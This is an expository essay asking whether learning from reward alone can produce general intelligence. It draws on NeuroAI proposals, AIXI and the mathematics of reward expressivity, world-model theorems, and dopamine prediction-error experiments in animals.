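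So a mammal's genome must contain rules for growing a brain. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador thinks that this "genomic bottleneck" favours rules general enough to serve many purposes, and notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. The small size of the human genome may even be an advantage, since evolution could have made it larger, as it did in the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours.

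This arithmetic also supports the case for learning from reward. Everything a human brain inherits has to fit into less than a gigabyte, so the rest of its detail must come from growth, chance and experience. Another of Zador's examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules, which is an RL problem. An animal that inherited only a good architecture, a learning rule and a source of reward would also fit his numbers. The behaviour of newborn animals, not the size of the genome, shows that they inherit more than this.

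Machines may not need the innate abilities that animals rely on. Zador explains innate behaviour by comparing two species that are equally capable as adults. One is at 98% of its adult performance at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. Learning is the better strategy only when it leads to better performance in the end, or when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A robot can make its mistakes in a simulator, and its makers can copy what it learns into every other robot, so learning slowly has few drawbacks for a machine beyond the extra computing time.

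Zador describes evolution as "a kind of reinforcement algorithm", with the number of offspring as its signal. Evolution is an outer loop that runs over generations, and each animal's learning is an inner loop. Silver and colleagues also treat evolution as a case of reward maximisation, so they can reply that the innate structure in animals came from a search driven by reward. This is a good reply in principle, because if selection for reproductive success produced the genome, then reward was enough to produce human intelligence at least once.

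The reply gives deep RL limited practical support. By Zador's account, evolution's search took hundreds of millions of years and quadrillions of individuals. Its feedback was roughly one number per lifetime, and it improved genomes by variation and selection, without a value function or a TD error. This is evidence that reward can be enough given an astronomical amount of experience, but it does not settle whether deep RL could do the same with the computing power that a company can buy. Researchers who want to skip most of that search therefore have a reason to study the brain it produced.

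Engineers could also try an outer loop of their own. Zador suggests that they optimise wiring rules as well as weights. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) later restated the problem of growing complex circuits from a small genome in terms of artificial networks, to study it quantitatively.

### Aircraft and animals

A common objection is that aircraft fly without flapping. Someone who works at Marr's upper two levels can answer that aircraft and birds still share the principle of the wing. Zador answers that an aircraft beats a bird on speed, altitude and cargo but can't dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He makes the stronger claim that what people call general intelligence is likewise a specialised set of human abilities, and that a machine would need the brain's design principles to match it.

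Recent progress in AI counts against the strong form of this claim. In 2019, Zador listed language and reasoning among the abilities in which artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador, Fellous and colleagues acknowledge that language models pass professional examinations, write working code and solve open problems in mathematics. These models learned from text that human brains produced, and Zador and colleagues trace the models' attention mechanism to research on the cortex, but the designers did not base the models' overall design on the brain.

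Zador had also suggested that matching a mouse was the hard part and that human intelligence might be a small step further, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce mammals and modern humans appeared only in the last few hundred thousand. Machines have acquired much of what is distinctively human without first matching a mouse. They remain much worse than animals at physical tasks, such as building a nest or stalking prey, so his claim that animal abilities are hard to match has held up better.

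In 2023, *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, by Zador and many co-authors, proposed an "embodied Turing test" as a goal. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal would have to handle the physical world as well as the living animal does. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. The test concerns only behaviour, so a robot trained purely on reward could pass it, and that would strongly support the case for learning from reward.

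### Many training signals instead of one

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a cost function, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) suggest that the brain also optimises cost functions, but uses many, which differ between regions and change as the animal matures. They also think that this learning takes place within specialised structures suited to the problems an animal has to solve.

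Marblestone and colleagues expect the brain to use many cost functions because a general method for finding patterns won't necessarily find the ones an animal needs, or find them in a useful order. Hands and the direction of a person's gaze matter a great deal to a baby, but raw visual statistics may not single them out. Marblestone and colleagues describe a computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues that addresses this problem. A simple built-in detector picks out moments when one thing sets another in motion, and the mover is often a hand. The model uses these moments as labels to learn what hands look like. Given a face detector and the assumption that people tend to look towards hands, it can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

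This kind of learning needs no human labels, and its built-in part is simple enough for a genome to specify. Frogs, for example, have retinal circuitry that acts as a "bug detector". A crude rule for faces, such as two dots above a line, could be enough for a baby to start learning about people.

Marblestone and colleagues also suggest that the brain reuses the mechanisms of RL to train many local networks, each with its own internal signal. Their proposal supports using RL as an algorithm, but it counts against the idea that one reward trains everything. Silver and colleagues could accept part of it, since they allow an agent to learn from predictions and other signals. But they would expect the agent to work out which signals are useful, whereas Marblestone and colleagues think evolution had to arrange many of those signals in advance.

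Steven Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's plan for controlling RL agents, has developed a related model of the whole brain, which Adam Marblestone explains in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It starts with almost nothing useful in it, rather like a neural network with random weights. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution fixed most of its circuits, which control innate reflexes and supply the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

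On this model, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception because their steering subsystems reward different things, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. A young animal could not learn from a reward for reproduction, because it would come too late. Evolution instead built in earlier rewards, for food and warmth but also for play and exploration. Silver and colleagues' pebble collector had no such early rewards, so it might never discover the quarry.

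Byrnes has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to ideas they cannot represent. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague. He proposes circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one that triggers laughter. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken. A baby laughs when tickled because laughter is an innate response to mild danger in a safe setting. After years of practice, the same assessor can respond to a joke.

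One Thought Assessor is a value function that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and there may be hundreds or thousands of other Thought Assessors. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares this arrangement to actor–critic RL with a world model and a multidimensional value function. If he is right, the brain already runs something close to what RL researchers want to build, which supports the conjecture that RL can produce general intelligence. But the reward would be far more elaborate than a count of pebbles.

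It is less clear how much of that elaborate reward a machine would need. Byrnes suspects a machine could become generally intelligent with a small part of it, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and speech, and might need that part only early in training. He thinks intelligence does not depend on the drives behind sympathy and guilt.

Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated. He cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had put its specific instructions there, but a count of cell types can't show what the cells compute.

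Byrnes also argues that building a brain-like AGI requires far less understanding than explaining the brain does, which is his answer to people who think scientists know too little about the brain to copy it. He compares it to training an image-recognition network, which engineers routinely do without knowing what each trained weight contributes. On this view, Jonas and Kording's result is less discouraging because nobody has to decode an adult brain, though researchers would still have to identify the learning rules and the innate signals.

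The history Sutton reviewed in "The Bitter Lesson" counts against building in structure by hand, because general methods with more computation have repeatedly worked better. Marblestone now accepts much of this. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but can still learn from brains which training signals to use. This is a narrower claim than the 2016 proposal, which treated specialised architecture as essential. Even the narrower claim could fail if machines learn to design good rewards. Zador's idea of searching for wiring rules is less vulnerable to Sutton's argument, because search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends.

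### The case in 2026

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for about seventy researchers and programme managers from neuroscience, AI, robotics and related fields. Zador and colleagues based a research roadmap on the workshop, and its current draft dates from October 2026. They say that today's AI handles the physical world badly, learns in a limited and brittle way, and wastes energy and data, and they think scaling alone is unlikely to close these three gaps.

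Zador and colleagues illustrate the gap in physical skills with a system that passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. They blame this gap on training with static data that other people collected. Their remedy is to design a robot's body and its controller together, as evolution did, and to have the robot learn by predicting the results of its own actions. Tendons, for example, store and release energy during walking, so the nervous system has less to do. They call RL agents a "partial exception" because these agents learn from their own actions, though usually in games or simulators. One of the robotics successes they cite, champion-level drone racing, came from RL.

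Zador and colleagues object that most AI systems stop learning when training ends. An image classifier that learned at one hospital gets worse at another, where the scanners and patients differ, and cannot correct itself. They want AI to have several memory systems that work at different speeds, along with layers of control. Their example is the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves. It takes about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. When someone gets new glasses, the reflex is slightly wrong, and the cerebellum detects the error and recalibrates the reflex over hours or days. The brain then moves the corrected setting into the fast circuit. Silver and Sutton want continual learning too, but they expect it to come from better RL algorithms and longer streams of experience.

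To argue that the brain is more efficient, Zador and colleagues compare the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model with the 20 watts that a human brain uses. The training energy would run one brain for about 285,000 years. The brain's advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the comparison leaves out evolution. Zador had argued in 2019 that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. A model also needs to be trained only once for millions of people to use it, while every child has to learn anew.

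The roadmap's proposed remedies include neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a signal arrives, and its long-term goal is a supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt. These proposals concern Marr's implementation level, which Hassabis and colleagues had thought less relevant. Saving energy is a sensible reason to work at that level, but it isn't evidence that a machine needs such hardware to be intelligent.

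The roadmap also includes simulated brains joined to simulated bodies. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zador and colleagues think a coarse simulation of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years, and they hope to simulate a primate brain in ten years and a human brain in twenty. They accept that a wiring map alone does not produce behaviour. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of their chip but did not learn from it how the chip worked.

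Zador and colleagues offer all this as a complement to industry's work, so that alternatives will be ready whether the present approach levels off in three years or in fifteen. In the full workshop report, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go further and hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, partly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is weak evidence, because those examples are also all made of living cells, and few people in AI think that cells are necessary.

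The Astera Institute, which Jed McCaleb co-founded in 2020, is funding the brain-based approach. Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how neurons represent faces. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced more than $1 billion over the next decade for AGI research. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Vicarious, where he used ideas from the visual system to break text CAPTCHAs (the distorted words websites use to keep out bots) with little training data.

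McCaleb expects transformers, the networks behind today's language models, to keep improving, but he objects that almost all the money goes into them, which leaves other designs unexplored. His objection is a new form of the 2017 argument about a vast design space. The difference is that a second approach now works for many tasks, and the question is whether the field has settled on it too early.

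RL researchers also study many of the research questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI*. These include how an agent can keep learning as its environment changes, how it can connect a rare reward to the actions that earned it, how high-level planning arises, and which structures an agent needs to reason about things that did not happen. George's team hopes to find answers in the organisation of the neocortex, whereas Sutton would look for general learning algorithms.

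Tsao's group is testing the idea that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words and grammar. The researchers plan to record from large numbers of neurons to identify the units, then stimulate neurons in new combinations that the rules predict should produce a particular perception. This is a more demanding test than removing parts to see what fails. Jonas and Kording could disable a transistor without understanding it, but writing a working program into their chip would require knowing how it represents instructions.

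## What mathematics says about reward and general agents

Mathematicians can check parts of the case for learning from reward without experiments on brains or networks. They have defined an agent that maximises reward perfectly, and by one measure it is the most intelligent agent possible. Their results are less favourable on which goals a reward can express and how long a learner might take to find out what earns it.

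### The ideal reward maximiser

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they let each environment supply its own reward, so that the goal is part of the environment, and they cap the total reward in any environment at 1. An agent π then has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

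The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

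The measure favours breadth. A program that earns the full reward in a single environment of 20 bits and nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth. An agent that earns only a tenth of the reward in an environment of 5 bits gets 0.1/32 from that environment alone, over 3,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

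Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) had already described AIXI, the agent that does best on such a measure. At every step, AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced what it has observed so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. It then picks the action with the highest expected future reward under this weighted mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action that reduces its uncertainty already has a high expected reward if the knowledge will be useful later. AIXI stops exploring when the knowledge won't be useful.

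AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same weighted sum that the measure uses, a result that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls "not surprising". Reward maximisation is enough for intelligence here by definition, so someone who doubts that reward is enough will doubt the definition. But the result shows that the idea is coherent. With unlimited computing power, one objective and one rule for choosing actions would be enough to do best on average across all these environments, with no separate designs for perception, memory or planning.

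Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Finding the shortest program that produces some data means running all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which will stop. Hutter's reduced version considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps, which takes about t × 2ˡ steps per decision. Even with l = 100, enough for about a dozen characters of text, a computer that ran a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years for each decision.

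A deeper problem is that K depends on the programming language used to write the programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of language can be disastrous for an agent that acts. Legg and Hutter had thought it nearly harmless, because changing the language changes K by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter constructed languages in which AIXI starts out almost certain that any departure from some fixed behaviour will lead to zero reward for ever. AIXI then never departs from that behaviour unless it expects the behaviour to earn almost nothing. A system that only predicts would soon discover such a mistake from the data, but AIXI never collects the data that would correct it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective", since a suitable language can put almost any agent near the top and AIXI near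 the bottom.

Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. But even the ideal reward maximiser's behaviour depends on its initial beliefs, which is the issue that divides the two routes to AGI. People also care about how well an agent does in this world rather than on average over all possible worlds. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, where an agent that already knows a good deal about roads would drive much more safely than AIXI.

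The theory of AIXI makes reward sufficient by definition, but AIXI itself consists of a very good predictor with a planner on top. Recent work suggests that the predictor could account for most of its ability. Genewein and colleagues take this as some support for pretraining a large network on prediction before adding reward, though they describe the argument as neither complete nor conclusive.

### Which goals a reward can express

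Sutton claims that a sum of rewards can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that if he is right, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. The ranking also covers gambles between histories. They prove that a reward based only on the agent's latest observation and action can express the ranking exactly when it meets five conditions:

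1. For any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
2. The ranking never goes round in a circle. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
3. Mixing both options with the same alternative doesn't change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
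4. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Adding the same step to the start of two futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount factor, which can depend on the step, but it can't reverse their order.

Some reasonable goals don't meet these conditions. Suppose the owner of a driverless taxi wants the highest fares possible, as long as the taxi averages no more than 10 minutes late. Plan A earns $20 a trip and is 10 minutes late, while plan B earns $30 and is 14 minutes late, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose half of the trips follow a third plan that earns $10 and is always on time. Combined with A, it averages $15 and 5 minutes late. Combined with B, it averages $20 and 7 minutes late, which is within the limit, so the owner now prefers B. This reversal breaks the third condition.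 A rule that safety always comes first, however much time it takes, breaks the fourth.

The fifth condition rules out some very simple tasks. Imagine an agent that goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its task is to press the same colour in both rooms, and either colour will do. The designer has four rewards to set, one for each button in each room. If R₁ is the reward for red in room 1, and so on, a round trip earns the following amounts (ignoring discounting, which doesn't affect the argument):

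| Room 1 | Room 2 | Does it fulfil the task? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Yes | R₁ + R₂ |
| Blue | Blue | Yes | B₁ + B₂ |
| Red | Blue | No | R₁ + B₂ |
| Blue | Red | No | B₁ + R₂ |

The two correct behaviours together earn R₁ + R₂ + B₁ + B₂, and the two incorrect ones earn the same total, so no choice of numbers can make both correct behaviours earn more than both incorrect ones. If both correct behaviours earn the maximum, both incorrect ones do too.

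This is a variant of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which an agent must take a different action in each of two states. Swapping the colours in one room turns one task into the other. In their larger example, an agent on a grid should pick any one direction and always move in it. Abel and colleagues proved that such failures exist for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of sequences of events. They also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

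Abel and colleagues also found efficient methods that construct a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise report that none does. These methods require the designer to know the environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is a difficulty for a general agent that has to work in many environments.

A defender of reward can reply that the reward may depend on the whole history. In the two rooms, the agent need only remember the last colour it pressed, and a reward of 1 for pressing the same colour again makes exactly the right behaviours best. Bowling and colleagues generalise this to any goal that meets the first four conditions. Such a goal gives every history a number for how good it is, and the reward for each step can be the change in that number, so that the rewards add up to the value of the whole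 history.

This reply works in principle, but it makes the reward harder to learn from. Such a reward may require complete memory of the past, and long histories almost never repeat. After 40 button presses, there are about a trillion possible sequences of colours. The reply also doesn't work for the taxi owner's limit, which applies to an average over many trips and breaks a condition that history-based reward still needs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also covers modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

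These results don't refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which requires only that pursuing some reward would call for general intelligence, not that every goal has a matching reward. They matter most to designers, who may be unable to express the goal they have in mind as a simple reward.

### Several rewards at once

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to compressing everything an agent cares about into one number. They would give the agent a separate reward for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting prevents the agent from choosing some good compromises.

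Suppose a squirrel can have a day with 10 units of food and no water, a day with 10 units of water and no food, or a day with 4 units of each. If food has weight w between 0 and 1 and water has weight 1 − w, the three days are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two values is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced day. Maximizing the smaller of the two amounts does select it, because the smaller amounts are 0, 0 and 4.

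The example works only if each day counts separately. If only the long-run average matters, a squirrel that alternates between the two extreme days gets an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both counts. Weighted sums cause trouble when an agent can't make up for one extreme day with another, for instance because a day without water would kill it.

A designer could also reward the squirrel at the end of the day with a single number, the smaller of its two totals, so that the balanced day earns the most. If that reward is spread over the day, it depends on history. The first drink earns 1 if the squirrel has already eaten and nothing if it hasn't, so the agent must keep track of both totals. The usual weighted sum is therefore too limited, but this does not prove that every single-number reward is. Any agent has to choose one action, and if its way of choosing between combinations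 of food and water meets the first four conditions, a single number describes those choices.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger practical argument. An agent that learns about food and water separately can change its behaviour immediately when it becomes thirsty. An agent that has only ever seen a fixed mixture of the two can't tell which part of its reward came from water. They argue that animals also have many objectives, which operate on different timescales. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours. To track salt alone, the body uses taste, signals from the gut and detectors of the blood's concentration. Byrnes's model of the brain, which has many separate predictors, would be consistent with this account.

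An agent pursuing one reward might develop such separate signals by itself, as Silver and colleagues suggest. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept this possibility but think designers would do better to supply the objectives directly. The agent could then learn a set of good policies for different trade-offs, and people could review its behaviour and adjust the trade-off. People must still decide which objectives to include, and any they forget go unprotected.

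### Finding the reward

An agent can have a good reward function and never find the reward. The standard illustration is a combination lock that takes 20 choices between left and right and opens for only one sequence. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so an agent choosing at random needs about a million tries on average. With 40 choices, it needs about a trillion. At a thousand tries a second, the shorter lock takes about 17 minutes and the longer one about 35 years.

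The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. How much it helps depends on the lock. If the lock clicks after each correct choice and resets after a wrong one, every failed attempt reveals the right choice at one more position. An agent that seeks new clicks and remembers what it has learned needs at most 21 attempts to open the shorter lock and 41 to open the longer one. If the lock is silent until the end, the bonus can only stop the agent from repeating sequences, which cuts the average for the shorter lock from about a million attempts to half a million.

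Bonuses can also mislead an agent. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty may keep watching television static because static never repeats. AIXI would not do this, since it values information only for the reward it expects the information to bring, but practical agents cannot calculate that exactly.

Prior knowledge helps with either lock. An agent that knows the first ten choices has only 1,024 sequences left to try. Each reliable bit of information about the combination halves the search, whether it comes from a genome, a designer or someone who has opened the lock. False information can make success impossible, because an agent that is certain the first choice is left will never open a lock that starts with right. The brain-based route offers prior knowledge, and even a small amount can greatly shorten the search.

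With an accurate world model, the agent can try a million sequences in simulation and enter only the one that works. The search still takes computing time, and a model that only records past attempts is useless here because every attempt so far has failed.

Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about Sutton's argument for general methods that use more computation. Brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, even with more computing power. Progress came from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions, partial models and learned estimates of value. A machine can learn many of these for itself, so the point qualifies Sutton's view without refuting it.

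### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that handles many long-range goals must contain a world model. AI researchers had long disputed whether agents need one at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at it and reacting.

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another. A goal may include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might be asked either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer. The agent counts as general if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch what it does can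 work out the probability of each result of each action in its environment.

The proof uses something like a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and the questioner wants to discover this from the agent's behaviour. The questioner offers a choice between two goals. The agent can press a left-hand button and then try for the door to open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and try for more than k. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely. When k is small it presses the right-hand button, and when k is large it presses the left-hand one. The switch comes at about k = 70, which reveals the probability. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered figure is at most

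√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.007 when n is 10,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Rare events are an exception. The error can be large compared with a very small probability, so an imperfect agent can remain ignorant of them.

Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action don't need a model of their environment, because they have to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that one can learn nothing about how likely actions are to work from the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind.

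They also ran a small experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also shows that the agent doesn't have to master as wide a range of goals.

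Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This conclusion is compatible with learning from reward, because the theorem concerns what a capable agent's behaviour contains, however the agent learned it. A network trained with a model-free method could acquire a model of the world without anyone designing one. The theorem does not prove that the agent uses this model to plan, but it does imply that an agent cannot become general without learning how the world behaves.

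The theorem also covers only agents that can pursue many goals on request. An agent trained to open one lock needs to learn only the combination. Silver and colleagues think a single reward in a rich enough world would force an agent to master many sub-goals. If they are right, the theorem implies that the agent would also learn a world model, but the theorem does not support their claim about sub-goals.

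### Small agents in a big world

If general agents need accurate models, the size of the world becomes a problem. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is that, in many problems, the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent cannot observe all of it or store the right action for every situation. Even a camera with 20 × 20 black-and-white pixels can produce 2⁴⁰⁰ different images, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Larger computers may not close the gap, because the world will also contain other large computers whose behaviour the agent has to predict.

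By contrast, AIXI has unlimited capacity to consider every possible world. Richens and colleagues accept that real agents lack this capacity. They say that where learning a good model is infeasible, no one can guarantee that an agent will handle long-range goals, and it will have to learn partly while acting. Javed and Sutton likewise favour agents that keep learning what matters now over agents that learn a fixed solution once. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

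A small agent therefore has to leave most of the world out of its model. The big world hypothesis does not settle whether the agent should learn what to keep from experience or start with some of that knowledge built in.

Theorems can settle claims about all goals or all agents, since one counterexample refutes such a claim. The two-room task, for example, refutes the idea that a simple reward can express everything. Theorems are much less help in determining whether a particular deep network will learn enough in the real world. Most proofs about learning assume a finite world whose rules never change and where the agent can always return to where it was. Majeed (2021) notes in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* that the real world isn't like this, since people can't revisit their past and what they see at one moment doesn't tell them everything they need.

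The lock is also a worst case, and we can't work out mathematically how many real problems resemble it. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, too many for blind search, yet AlphaZero learned to play it from wins and losses once it had the rules. Go is much more like the lock that clicks, because similar positions tend to have similar values, so experience of one helps with others, and an agent that plays against itself always has an opponent it can sometimes beat. Whether the same is true of finding food, using tools or learning a language depends on how those problems are structured and on what the learner brings to them, which we can find out only by studying learners.

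## What recordings and experiments in animals show

Most of what neuroscientists know about how animals learn from reward comes from studying cells that release dopamine. These cells are few and lie in the midbrain, but their fibres reach much of the rest of the brain, so they could affect learning in many places at once. Their relevance to the dispute about AGI depends on how much of an animal's intelligence they help to build.

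### From juice to cue

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that dopamine cells signal the TD error. Schultz had recorded single dopamine cells in awake monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get fruit juice. Early in training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on. By then the cells fired the burst after the light, and their firing rate did not change when the juice arrived.

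When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come, more than a second after the light and with nothing in between to mark the time. Juice that arrived half a second early or late brought the burst back. A TD learner's error behaves in much the same way when the learner is trained on a cue and a drop of juice.

Schultz and colleagues also described the limits of the match. Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine cells. Apple and juice produced the same burst, so the signal does not show which reward arrived, and an animal that learned from it alone might approach food when it was thirsty. Vamplew and colleagues later raised a similar objection to single-number rewards in machines. The computer model that Schultz and colleagues used also needed a separate adjustable weight for each moment after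 the light, and nobody knew how the brain keeps track of time.

### Adding an error on purpose

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out that recordings alone cannot show that the signal causes learning. An effect called blocking offers a good way to test whether it does. If a rat has learned that a tone means food, and a lamp then comes on together with the tone and food still follows, the rat learns little about the lamp, however often it sees the two together. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

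If dopamine supplies the error, making the cells fire as the food arrives should cause the rat to learn about the lamp anyway. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested this in rats whose dopamine cells carried a light-sensitive protein. The rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and each time a rat collected sugar, a laser made its dopamine cells fire for a second. A day later, the experimenters flashed the lamp without the sound, sugar or laser.

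These rats spent more time at the port than control rats that lacked the gene that made the cells respond to the laser, and more than control rats that received the laser pulses between trials. The difference was clear on the first test trial but only a trend over all three (p = 0.055), so this result rests largely on one trial per rat.

In a second set of tests, which gave firmer results, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with water, and later with nothing, and fired the laser when the sugar would have come. The control rats soon lost interest. The stimulated rats kept going to the port, though less than before, and part of the difference between the groups lasted into the next day, when the laser stayed off. Rats offered two flavours did not come to prefer the one paired with the laser, which suggests that the laser did not simply make the sugar taste better.

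It is less clear what the rats learned. A rat might go to the port because the lamp has become valuable to it, or because the lamp makes it expect sugar. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments that tried to distinguish the two. Researchers activated rats' dopamine cells while the animals learned which events went together, with and without reward. The cues did not gain value, but the rats linked them to whatever came next, even when that was another cue with no value. This is closer to learning a world model than to the simplest kind of TD learning, which stores only values.

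### Many predictions at once

In the 1997 account, all the cells carry roughly the same error, measured from the average reward. AI researchers later found that agents often did better when they learned the whole range of possible rewards, an approach called distributional RL. This requires only a small change to the algorithm, in which each of many predictors gives a different relative weight to good and bad surprises.

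Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice, with equal chances. A predictor that adjusts three times as strongly when the reward is larger than predicted settles at 7.5 drops, because there the upward adjustment after 10 drops (3 × 2.5) balances the downward adjustment after 0 drops (1 × 7.5). A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. If 5 drops then arrive, the first predictor has a negative prediction error and the second a positive one.

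Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, using recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired above their normal rate and 10 fired below it. The amount at which a cell switched from one response to the other in half of the data predicted where it switched in the other half, so the differences between cells were not noise. In a second task, three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. For 10 of 31 cells, the response to the 50% odour was closer to the response to the 90% odour, and for 9 it was closer to the response to the 10% odour. Chance alone would have produced about three such cells in total. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports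 similar variety in the frontal cortex of primates.

Here neuroscientists used an idea from machine learning to decide what to look for, which is the reverse of engineers taking designs from the brain. But the agreement between that idea and the findings also gives engineers the kind of support for an algorithm that Hassabis and colleagues hoped to get from the brain.

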